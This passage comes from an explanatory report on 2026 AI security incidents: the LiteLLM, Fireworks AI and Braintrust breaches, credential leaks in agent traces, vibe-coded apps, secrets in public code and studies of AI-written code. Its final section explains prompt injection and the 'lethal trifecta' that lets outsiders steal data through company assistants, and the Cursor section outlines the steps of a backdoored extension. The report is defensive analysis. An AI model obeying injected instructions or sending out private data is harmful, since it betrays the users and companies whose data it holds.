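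On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but the company had given them one with far more access than this required. The attacker used the token to collect other engineers' tokens and credentials for internal systems, with a "primary focus" on keys for AI model providers.

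Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish one, because it wanted to release fixes more often. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

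| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | A poisoned security scanner | A key published in May and never revoked |
| How the malicious version came out | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release process |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Affected for about two and a half hours |

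The October attack was a much greater threat to gateways. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) confirmed that the malware was in the public Docker images as well as on PyPI. Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) cites an analysis by the security company SafeDep and reports that the malware also took provider keys directly from the gateway's database. Customers with LiteLLM's private enterprise version were unaffected.

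Checking signatures can expose a file that an outsider uploaded, as in March, but it didn't help in October, when both the signature and the release process were genuine. Delaying installation would have worked better in both cases, because each attack was over within three hours. PyPI recommends setting installation tools to ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. Urgent security fixes then arrive late unless the company makes an exception for them.

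Jensen and Wang do not name the attacker. They say the company has begun revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including tokens it has no reason to think anyone stole.

### Braintrust's request to its customers

Companies usually run LiteLLM on their own machines, so its makers do not hold most users' keys. But Braintrust, which sells an online service for testing and monitoring AI features, holds keys that customers give it so that it can connect to the models they use, according to Paubox's *Braintrust tells customers to rotate API keys after AWS account breach* (2026).

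On 4 May 2026, Braintrust learned that an intruder had entered one of its AWS accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust emailed customers the next day, telling them how to replace their keys and what signs of misuse to look for. The company also locked the account and replaced its own internal credentials.

It is less clear how many keys the intruder took. SecurityWeek describes the stored keys as compromised, while *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports only potential exposure. Braintrust's advice to replace the keys was sensible either way, since doing so usually takes little effort and waiting for proof gives a thief more time to use them.

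The Braintrust intruder could threaten many customers' keys by getting into one company's cloud account, whereas TeamPCP had to get its code onto each victim's machines. Companies that had already pinned their LiteLLM version or used the official Docker image were safe without further action. If Ostrand had stored its keys with Braintrust, neither precaution would have protected them.

But Braintrust knew who its customers were and could write to all of them within a day. LiteLLM had no list of the people who had installed it from PyPI or received it inside another toolkit, so it could only publish a notice and some programs for checking build records. Some of the companies on CloudSEK's list may have learned of their exposure in August, almost five months after the theft.

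Braintrust could not cancel its customers' keys for them, however. Like the Drift customers who had connected a service with an API key, each customer had to create a new key, put it into every program that used the old one and then delete the old one.

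## The Fireworks AI breaches and their effect on Uber, Cursor and Notion

Like Braintrust, the inference provider Fireworks AI stored its customers' keys. It also held some of their datasets and credentials for storage that the customers ran themselves. Intruders got into Fireworks' systems twice in October 2026, and the breaches soon affected three of its customers. Uber lost images of driver's licences, and Notion lost chat transcripts. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, unknowingly served malware to its users.

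Fireworks runs freely downloadable AI models for other companies. It was founded in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

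### How Fireworks' account widened

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It published a bulletin on 9 October and a much longer list of losses on 9 November. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the two.

In October, Fireworks said the intruder had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job runs a set of test questions through a model and scores the answers. Scoring may need another company's service, such as a second model that grades the answers, so customers store keys and tokens with the job.

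| | Bulletin of 9 October | Update of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and tokens that customers had stored | Reached in a limited number of accounts | Reached in a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing information | No sign of access | Reached |
| Customers' datasets | No evidence of access | Reached in a limited set of accounts |
| Customers' models | No evidence of access | Incomplete model weights reached in a limited set of accounts |
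| Live requests to models | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

The billing information included addresses, invoices, account balances and usage records, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Fireworks does not store card numbers, so the intruder could not take any.

Fireworks had been investigating for three days when it wrote the October bulletin, and "no evidence" may have accurately described what it knew. But customers who took this to mean their datasets were safe had to wait a month for the correction.

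Some of the added losses came from another intrusion. On 23 October a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines had a security incident. The next day an attacker used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal cites an unnamed person who said the intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The file count doesn't show how many customers were affected, because one dataset may consist of thousands of files.

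杨 reports that Fireworks detected the 24 October intrusion the same day. Fireworks says it has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since 25 October. With help from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, the company replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and isolated the affected systems.

Fireworks has not said how the attacker got its internal credentials. An infostealer, a phishing message or a key left in source code could each explain it, and the public evidence doesn't favour any of them. Fireworks' customers therefore cannot judge whether the company has closed the route the attacker used.

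### Uber's driver's licences

On 7 October an intruder used a service provider's credentials to enter a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for the provider's work. The intruder read images of driver's licences and also obtained names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, names the provider as Fireworks and takes the date from Uber's filing with Iowa's attorney general.

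The first public counts were much too low. State notices listed 1,873 people in Rhode Island, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 3,430 in South Carolina, according to EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026). Several outlets used the sum, 7,870, before Uber had given a national total. The Iowa filing then put the national figure at 149,346, about nineteen times as many. *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) describes those affected as Uber drivers.

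Uber said that its security systems raised no alert because the intruder had valid credentials, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026). Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* reports that Uber's own cloud security team managed the environment. Fireworks had permission to read the images, so an intruder reading them with its credentials looked much like Fireworks doing so. An alert would have had to rely on other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or an unusual number of downloads.

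The separate environment limited the damage. Uber said the stolen credentials did not give access to any of its other systems, so the intruder could not get from the licence images to other data, such as trip records.

Fireworks discovered the misuse and began containing it on 6 October, but its credentials for Uber's storage still worked on 7 October. It told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October and Uber had acted just as quickly, the theft might not have happened. Fireworks may not have known by then which credentials the intruder held but, like Context.ai in March, it could have assumed that the intruder held all of them.

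Sources differ on when Uber learned that it had lost data. According to CyberSec24, the provider said on 9 October that attackers had already entered Uber's storage. Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026) reports that an investigation established this on 13 October. Uber filed its notices with state authorities on 10 November, four weeks after the later date.

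Fireworks' October bulletin, issued the day it contacted Uber, reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' datasets. This can be reconciled with Uber's loss because the licence images were in Uber's storage, so a search of Fireworks' own systems for missing datasets would not have found the theft.

### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion's software for notes, documents and project plans includes an AI assistant that users can chat with. Fireworks ran some of the models that answered users' requests. It also sorted saved chats by type for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use Notion's AI. The stolen transcripts came from Insights. Notion (2026) says the incident affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces, the shared areas where a team or company keeps its pages.

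Notion learned of the problem in stages:

- On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data. Notion found only artificial test data in it.
- By the morning of 3 November Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and on 4 November it deleted all its data there.
- On 6 November Fireworks said that the intruders might have reached customer data after all.
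- On 8 November Fireworks confirmed which dataset it was, and Notion found the transcripts in it. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

Notion sensibly acted before it had any sign that customers' data was involved, but deleting the data on 4 November could protect it only from later intruders.

Notion describes the transcripts from the vast majority of affected workspaces as "unattributable". They had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, and they left out the results of any tools the assistant had used. This makes them less useful to a thief, although the text itself may identify the writer, as with other leaked chats.

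The word also describes only what the thief can see. Notion told affected customers that they could review their exposed chats inside their workspaces, so it must have been able to match most of the transcripts to their owners, probably by comparing them with its own records.

Notion advised these customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. A thief can still use a key from an unlabelled transcript if they can tell which service it opens, and many keys have a recognisable format.

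### From a Fireworks key to Cursor's internal tools

Cursor suffered the longest chain of consequences, and Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains most of it:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key for a storage bucket, an online folder that Cursor used to share data with it. An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks exposed, and copied data from the bucket.
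2. The bucket held coding agent traces, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them to train models.
3. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.
4. Starting with these credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use. There the attacker reached archived source code, customer support messages, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.
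5. On 29 October the attacker used a credential from Cursor's internal data to place altered copies of a popular extension where Cursor's users would download them.

The key in step 1 was read-only, so its holder could copy the traces but not change or delete them. This precaution failed because the bucket contained other credentials, and at least one credential that the attacker found later could change files elsewhere.

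Cursor does not say whose credentials gave access to its tools. A customer's key would not normally do so, so the most likely explanation is that Cursor's employees had used their own product at work and some of their sessions were in the bucket. Some of the credentials may also have been old, since most of the traces were from the previous year.

By the time the attacker reached the support messages, the attack resembled the theft of Cloudflare's support cases through Drift. Cursor's Privacy Mode applies to prompts and code, so it presumably would not have protected a user who had emailed a key to the company's support team.

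### Why agent traces contain credentials

Agent traces are useful for training because a model can learn from every step of a task, including failed attempts. But a complete trace also contains any secrets the agent came across.

Suppose a developer at Ostrand asks the coding agent why appointment reminders have stopped. The agent opens a settings file that contains the database password, then runs a test and gets an error message that contains the database's full address, including the same password. The agent fixes the fault. The developer never typed or saw the password, but the trace now contains it twice.

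Before a company shares its traces, it can run software to remove secrets from them. This software easily finds keys with a fixed format, such as AWS keys. A database password chosen by a person is harder to find because it may look like any other word. To catch every such password, the software would have to delete so much ordinary text that the traces would be of little use for training.

AI seems to have made the old problem of stored credentials worse in one respect. A person filling in a support form decides what to paste, whereas a coding agent chooses which files to open and may open dozens in one session.

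Cursor says the direct exposure affected fewer than 0.05% of users for traces and fewer than 0.01% of customers for API credentials. It is slightly unclear whether the 0.05% is a share of all users or only of those outside Privacy Mode.

Both percentages are reassuring for a typical user but are a poor measure of how serious the leak was. The attacker needed only a few working credentials to get into Cursor's tools, and the people who later downloaded the altered extension did not necessarily have any data in the bucket.

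### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor's editor accepts extensions, which are small programs that add features. One lets developers use Anthropic's Claude Code inside the editor. Cursor copies its extensions from a public collection called Open VSX into a cache, and users download them from there.

The attacker replaced copies of the extension in the cache. Open VSX never held the malicious code, so checking the extension there would not have helped, just as reading LiteLLM's source code would not have helped in March. Anthropic did not publish the altered copies, and the attack exploited no weakness in its product.

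Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, gives the period as 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or just over 11 hours. It says at most 5,000 users were affected. The later update describes them as users who had "potentially received" the malicious version. Cursor derives the figure from requests for certain cached files, so it is an upper limit on downloads and doesn't show how many computers the attacker controlled.

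The altered extension tried to open a back door through SSH, a standard system for logging in to a computer remotely:

1. It collected details of the computer and its user, including the names of environment variables, and sent them to the attacker's server.
2. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that the computer accepts for remote logins.
3. It tried to turn on the computer's remote login service.
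4. It tried to open a connection outwards to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could log in. A background script retried this about once a minute.

Step 3 failed on most machines because turning on the service requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked, and because the malicious code contained errors. Without the service, the attacker could not log in, even with a key on the list. Cursor persuaded the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline.

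Most of the 5,000 probably lost only some technical details, because the back door failed. Cursor still advised anyone with an infected computer to replace the credentials on it, because the attacker might have logged in to the few machines where step 3 worked. Removing the extension was not enough, because the background scripts kept running.

The notice of 29 October listed one malicious version, 2.1.313, and the update of 13 November added 2.1.312. A developer with 2.1.312 who read only the first notice could have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to check.

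### What the attacker did not reach at Cursor

According to Cursor, the attacker did not reach the systems that run its product, customers' code repositories or the requests users were sending at the time. Cursor said the attacker also did not reach the keys that certify its updates as genuine or the code for the Cursor app itself, which it keeps in a separate hosting system. Cursor checked its other extensions and found them authentic.

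The separate hosting system probably mattered most. Cursor has far more than 5,000 users, and an attacker who could publish a genuine-looking update to the app might have reached a large share of them.

Cursor says its own monitoring detected the intruder. The company switched off Fireworks' key, stopped using Fireworks to run models and replaced credentials across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. Where it could, it also restricted the networks from which its suppliers' credentials work. It last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

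Cursor handled customers' stolen keys more thoroughly than Braintrust could. It sent each affected team a list of the keys to replace and asked the services that had issued them to revoke them, so a key could stop working even if the customer ignored the email.

### What zero retention covers

Fireworks promises zero data retention for some of its services, meaning that it saves neither a customer's live requests nor the answers. 杨 reports that this is the default for Fireworks' inference service, its Training SDK (a toolkit for running training jobs from the customer's own programs) and a product called Nexus. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no impact on any of the three.

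This is believable, because an intruder cannot copy a record that the provider never made. The promise does not fully protect live requests, since an intruder who controlled the right servers could read them as they arrived. But the intruder would get only the traffic from the time they had control, not a year of saved chats.

Other work requires stored data. A training job usually goes through the same examples several times, perhaps over many hours. An evaluation has to ask each model the same questions so that the scores can be compared. For this work, either the provider keeps a copy of the data or the customer gives the provider lasting access to one.

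| Customer | What the intruder reached | Where it was | Why Fireworks had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Images of driver's licences | Storage that Uber had built for the provider | Work the provider did for Uber |
| Notion | Chat transcripts | A dataset at Fireworks | Sorting chats for the Insights feature |
| Cursor | Coding agent traces | Cursor's own storage bucket | Sharing data that Cursor could use for training |

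None of these losses is known to include live requests. The data lost at Uber and Cursor wasn't on Fireworks' systems, so a promise about what Fireworks keeps could not have protected it. The risk in those two cases depended on what Fireworks' credentials could access.

In Notion's case, the promise could cover a message when a user first sent it but not later. If Fireworks ran the model that answered a user's question, it would have discarded the question immediately. But when Notion later sent the saved chat to be sorted for Insights, the question became part of a dataset.

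Ostrand could easily overlook this. Suppose its contract with the inference provider promises zero retention for patients' messages. A year later, a developer uploads 5,000 old messages with corrected summaries to train a cheaper model. Nobody at Ostrand rereads the contract, because the provider and the kind of data are the same. The provider now stores those messages, and Ostrand could not have learned this from the original promise or a security certificate.

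Fireworks' response suggests that it saw the risk in the same place. It temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets for training and for batch inference, in which a customer submits a large file of requests to run later. The Training SDK stayed available.

### LLMjacking as the reported motive

Fireworks attributes the attack to a financially motivated group involved in LLMjacking, the resale of stolen access to AI models. A thief looks for a key or login that can run expensive models, then connects it to a proxy, a server that passes on other people's requests. Customers pay the thief a low price to send requests through the proxy, and the owner of the stolen account is billed for them.

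Stealing access to an AI account resembles cryptojacking, an older crime in which criminals use a victim's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking usually consumes resources gradually, whereas a stolen AI account can run up large charges within hours. The thief also needs little equipment, because the AI company does the computing.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, describes several incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2026. According to its figures, which Greig quotes, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thief's access. The victims were finance, retail, technology and transport organisations in North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

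TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says in its subheading that businesses can run up $100,000 "in minutes". The figures it quotes do not support this, because $100,000 in a day is about $70 a minute. They are also the worst that Mandiant saw among companies that asked for its help, so they are a poor guide to a typical loss. An attacker who kept up that pace would still run up $1 million in ten days, and many companies see a cloud bill only once a month.

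The motive fits the misuse that Fireworks found on 6 October. The intruder went for stored keys and tokens, some of which probably opened accounts with other AI companies. *Security Disclosure*, by Cooper (2026) of the hosting company Railway, adds some independent support. An intruder may have decrypted Railway customers' environment variables on 21 October, much as at Vercel. Railway believed this was part of a series of attacks on hosting companies "with the aim of compromising AI inference providers", and asked those providers to revoke its customers' keys.

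Railway had also paused all new releases while it investigated, even as it urged customers to replace every credential. A customer who revoked a key immediately might therefore have had a broken app until releases resumed.

The motive of reselling AI access explains the later events less well. Images of driver's licences are useful for identity fraud but have no obvious value to someone reselling AI access. The altered extension fits better, because developers' computers often hold AI keys, but it collected only the names of environment variables. The attackers would have had to return for the values, which they mostly could not do. Bot Mutiny notes that it could not check the attribution, which comes from Fireworks. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks tied the group to the early October intrusion but did not say who was responsible for the one on 24 October.

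### One intrusion or several

David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Notion and Cursor. All three incidents followed Fireworks' discovery on 6 October and trace back to Fireworks. One attacker may have worked through Fireworks' customer list, but other explanations are possible.

The Uber breach happened more than two weeks before the 24 October intrusion at Fireworks, so the intruder at Uber cannot have relied on that intrusion. Either Fireworks breach could have led to Notion's loss. There is weak evidence for the later one. Fireworks first warned Notion nine days after the attack on Fireworks' development machines, and when the company disclosed that attack, a spokesperson named both Notion and Cursor as customers it was helping. Cursor has not said when the attacker copied its bucket.

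Google's researchers also describe groups that break in and pass the access to others, who resell it. If that happened here, one theft of credentials could have supplied several unconnected attackers, one seeking identity documents and another a way into developers' computers. A single attacker could equally have returned to Fireworks on 24 October after losing the access used earlier in the month.

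## Data and credentials exposed by AI-written software

A company can also leak data through AI-written software, even if all its AI vendors are secure. Many people now build programs by describing what they want and accepting the code an AI tool produces, a practice called vibe coding. A program built this way can do everything its owner asked for and still show data to the wrong people.

### Bee Cheng Hiang's marketing emails

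On 25 April 2026, Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company known for its bak kwa (grilled pork), sent marketing emails that exposed more than 95,000 customer email addresses to other customers. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports that this was the first AI-related data breach reported to Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). The company had not used an AI tool in its operations before.

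An employee had asked the tool to write code that would email a list of customers in batches, but did not ask it to hide the recipients from one another. The program addressed each email to 1,000 customers, so a recipient could see up to 999 other customers' addresses. The correct code, which would have sent each customer a separate email, looked the same except for the position of a couple of brackets.

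The employee tested the program only by checking its activity logs and did not read the test email. Logs can show that emails were sent without showing what the recipients saw. Reading the email might not have revealed the fault either if the test went to a single address, because the fault appears only when a batch has at least two recipients.

The PDPC attributed the breach to human error and said the AI tool had not malfunctioned. It criticised Bee Cheng Hiang for relying on one employee, with no supervisor checking the work and no policy on using generative AI. The company notified the PDPC within two days, stopped the emails and told the affected customers. The PDPC found no evidence that anyone had misused the addresses.

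The PDPC could have fined the company up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever was higher. Instead, it accepted a voluntary undertaking on 2 September. The company agreed to get independent reviews of AI-written code that handles personal data, test bulk emails on dummy accounts, and automatically block mass emails with several addresses in one field. The block is probably the most useful of these measures, because it works no matter who wrote the program or how.

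People made this mistake long before generative AI, by pasting a mailing list into the "To" line. As the PDPC noted, the tool did what the employee asked. An experienced programmer given the same request would probably have hidden the addresses without being told, but the tool let the employee do the job without a programmer.

### Moltbook's missing access rule

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and message one another, attracted a lot of attention in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn’t write a single line of code for @moltbook", and said that AI had built it from his technical plan. On 31 January, researchers at Wiz found that anyone could read and change its whole database.

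Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the exposure to one setting. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, which hosts databases for websites. A site built on Supabase gives each visitor's browser a public key for requesting data. Anyone can find this key in the site's code, which is normally safe because the key only identifies the project.

The protection comes from Row Level Security, a set of rules that control which rows of a table each visitor may read or change. For example, a rule for private messages might allow only the sender and the recipient to read them. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key had administrator access to the database.

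Wiz found 1.5 million API tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Each token gave full control of one agent's account. The number of people affected was much smaller, because only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. Most of the email addresses seem to have come from a list of 29,631 people who had signed up for a later product.

Some of the private messages contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. An attacker could also have edited any post on the site. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could easily have used them to spread prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text in a page as if its user had written it.

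Moltbook closed the database in four rounds of fixes, finishing about three hours after Wiz first made contact. The first fix protected three tables, but visitors could still change posts. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, so others may have found it too. As with DeepSeek's open database, no theft has been confirmed.

A similar fault did lead to a theft in Singapore in June 2025. According to PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Stepup (Sup) Pte Ltd*, Stepup had not properly configured Row Level Security. Someone copied the personal data of about 607 people, including names, email addresses and schools, and posted it in Stepup's own channel on the chat service Discord.

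This kind of fault is hard to notice in ordinary use. Suppose an account manager at Ostrand asks a coding agent for a web page where clinics can see their appointments. She logs in as one clinic, sees the right appointments and publishes the page. She would find a missing access rule only if she logged in as a second clinic and requested the first one's records.

### Secrets in public code

Developers sometimes write a password or key directly into a program's code. If they publish the code, anyone can copy the credential. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such secrets, scans the public code on GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

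Public commits (saved sets of changes to code) grew even faster, by 43%, to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Developers leaked more secrets in total because they published much more code, and AI tools probably contributed to that growth.

Keys and tokens for AI services made up 1.28 million of the secrets, up 81% in a year. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. It also rescanned older code with its updated software, which should make the years easier to compare.

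Some setup guides for AI tools encourage developers to store credentials unsafely. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and several popular MCP guides tell developers to put a key directly in a settings file. Some developers then publish that file with the rest of their code. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in such files, and 2,117 still worked when it tested them.

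Leaked secrets often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting a key from the current version of a program does not hide it, because GitHub keeps earlier versions.

### Does AI-assisted code leak more secrets?

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line at the end that names Claude as a co-author. The company based its headline that AI-assisted commits leak secrets twice as often on this comparison, which has several weaknesses.

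The co-author line misses a lot of AI use. GitGuardian can't identify AI code if a developer pastes it in from a chatbot or removes the line. This unlabelled code ends up in GitGuardian's baseline, where it could hide part of a real difference between AI and human code. *Agent or Human?* (2026) instead tries to recognise agents' commits from their content. In a typical project, for example, Claude Code's commit messages had a median length of 73 words, against 10 for people's.

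Commit size probably matters more. From April 2025, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as the average, so each one was more likely to include a secret. The leak rates per line might be about the same. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a similar gap for another agent, OpenHands. Its commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for people in the same projects, though the sample had only 99 commits.

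Some of the extra leaks could also be due to inexperience, if beginners were more likely to use Claude Code. According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

Claude Code's leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to a new Claude model released in September or to changes in how people used the tool. These monthly figures are inconsistent with the yearly average of 3.2%, which is higher than the August peak of 3.1%. GitGuardian may have counted the two differently.

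GitGuardian has a commercial reason to emphasise the doubling, and its report ends by offering a free trial. Its finding that the gap closed is more believable because it works against that interest. The doubling describes part of 2025 and is a poor guide to current tools.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* also found that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. This is modest evidence that the code worked, but little evidence about whether it leaked secrets, because a program with a published password in it still runs and nobody has an obvious reason to undo the change.

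### Experiments with developers

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers, mostly freelancers, and split them into three equal groups. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. Each participant built a small web application where users could register, log in and save links. The researchers told all participants to pay attention to security.

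Two researchers then checked each program for five common weaknesses and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided. They compared only the 138 programs that worked:

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Stored passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Let visitors slip commands into database requests | 21% | 7% | 14% |
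| Let visitors plant code in a page | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Accepted requests forged by other websites | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The groups' average scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, although the paid group came close to significance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it provides no evidence that AI made the code less secure. All three groups scored poorly. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but previous security experience made no significant difference.

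Earlier experiments had conflicting results. As Jost and colleagues recount, Perry and colleagues found in a study of 47 participants that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. But Sandoval and colleagues found little difference among 58 students, and Asare and colleagues found that 25 participants using GitHub's Copilot wrote more secure code on a harder task. All three experiments used much older models, which completed short passages of code and did not build programs on their own.

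### Tests of coding agents

AI agents can now write a whole program without a developer looking at the code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, the researchers removed the vulnerable part of a program, which could be one function or thousands of lines, and asked the agent to rewrite it. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

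The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. They almost never avoided a weakness that depended on a policy missing from the instructions. Bee Cheng Hiang's visible addresses and Moltbook's open tables seem to be faults of this kind, since both systems needed a rule about who could see which data.

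In an older test, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) also found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote.

Wu and colleagues built every task around a mistake that real developers had already made, and favoured the harder cases among the public vulnerabilities. Ordinary programs contain plenty of code with no such pitfall, so the 25.1% doesn't mean that three-quarters of AI-written programs are insecure. No human programmers took the test, so it can't show whether they would have done better with the same instructions.

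AI-written code did much better when researchers managed the work carefully. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Code to rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. The agents turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, then planned the program, wrote it one feature at a time and reviewed the result. A person settled any question the manual left open. The researchers then fed large amounts of random input to both the new programs and the latest human-written versions.

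The AI versions were typically as reliable as the human ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors, which attackers can sometimes exploit, but were more likely to freeze. This is good evidence about crashes, but random input would not reveal that a database lets one customer read another's records. Also, few companies have a detailed manual for a program they haven't built yet. The models may also have learned something about the original programs in training, although the researchers noticed no similarities in the code.

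### Why the results conflict

Egli and Balebako (2026) argue in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that many comparisons of human and AI-written code treat people and models differently. One large study gave models descriptions taken from finished human code, so their task differed from the original programmers' task. Another gave both the same instructions, but one person wrote all the human code. Egli and Balebako want researchers to give people and models the same task, instructions and testing conditions.

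Differences in the instructions also seem to explain much of the conflict between these results. Jost and colleagues asked for secure code, and Shafique and colleagues gave their agents a detailed specification and a review process. Wu and colleagues deliberately left security out of their instructions, as many people who use coding agents do by accident. The results are compatible, because agents may write fairly secure code under careful direction and still miss requirements that nobody states.

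It is less clear how much a simple request for secure code would help. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites 360 controlled runs by Deng and colleagues, in which small changes to the prompt were the most effective remedy tested. But *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* calls current prompting methods inadequate. A general request would probably remind an agent to store passwords properly, but it wouldn't specify which Ostrand employees should see a patient's messages.

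Someone who knows enough to spot faults has to check AI-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined changes to the top 1,000 projects on GitHub and found that people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings, while AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine code. However, some types of vulnerability were more common in the AI-written code. When reviewers checked that code only superficially, its faults lasted longer and spread to more files and projects.

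## Company AI assistants misused by outsiders: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Binance

An AI assistant that can search a company's email and files is valuable to any outsider who can influence it. The outsider may not need a password, only to send an email that the assistant reads. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In October 2026, thieves used an internal AI tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as part of a theft of about $6.3 billion, but they reached the tool from an employee's computer.

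### Why assistants follow strangers' instructions

A language model receives one stream of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has to read. It cannot always distinguish the instructions from the material it is meant to work on. Prompt injection, which could have spread among Moltbook's agents, exploits this weakness.

The programmer Simon Willison named the technique "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands to the database separately from the visitor's text. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate instructions from other text for language models, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that there may never be one.

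In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: seeing private data, reading text that outsiders wrote, and sending information out.

Each ability is fairly harmless alone. An assistant that only summarises public web pages can be tricked, but it has no access to secrets. One that only searches Ostrand's contracts takes instructions only from Ostrand's staff and shows the answers only to them. One that only sends appointment reminders has no access to secrets, and no outsider tells it what to write.

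Two abilities are not enough for this kind of theft. An assistant that can read strangers' emails and search contracts, but cannot send anything, might give an employee a wrong answer without the stranger seeing a contract. It could still do other damage, such as deleting files, so Willison's analysis is a test for data theft, not for safety in general.

Companies can easily combine all three without noticing. The meeting assistant that Ostrand's account manager connected reads invitations from anyone who has her address, and it can search part of her mailbox. If its permissions also let it send the follow-up messages it drafts, it has all three. Each permission has an obvious use, and she granted them all on one consent screen.

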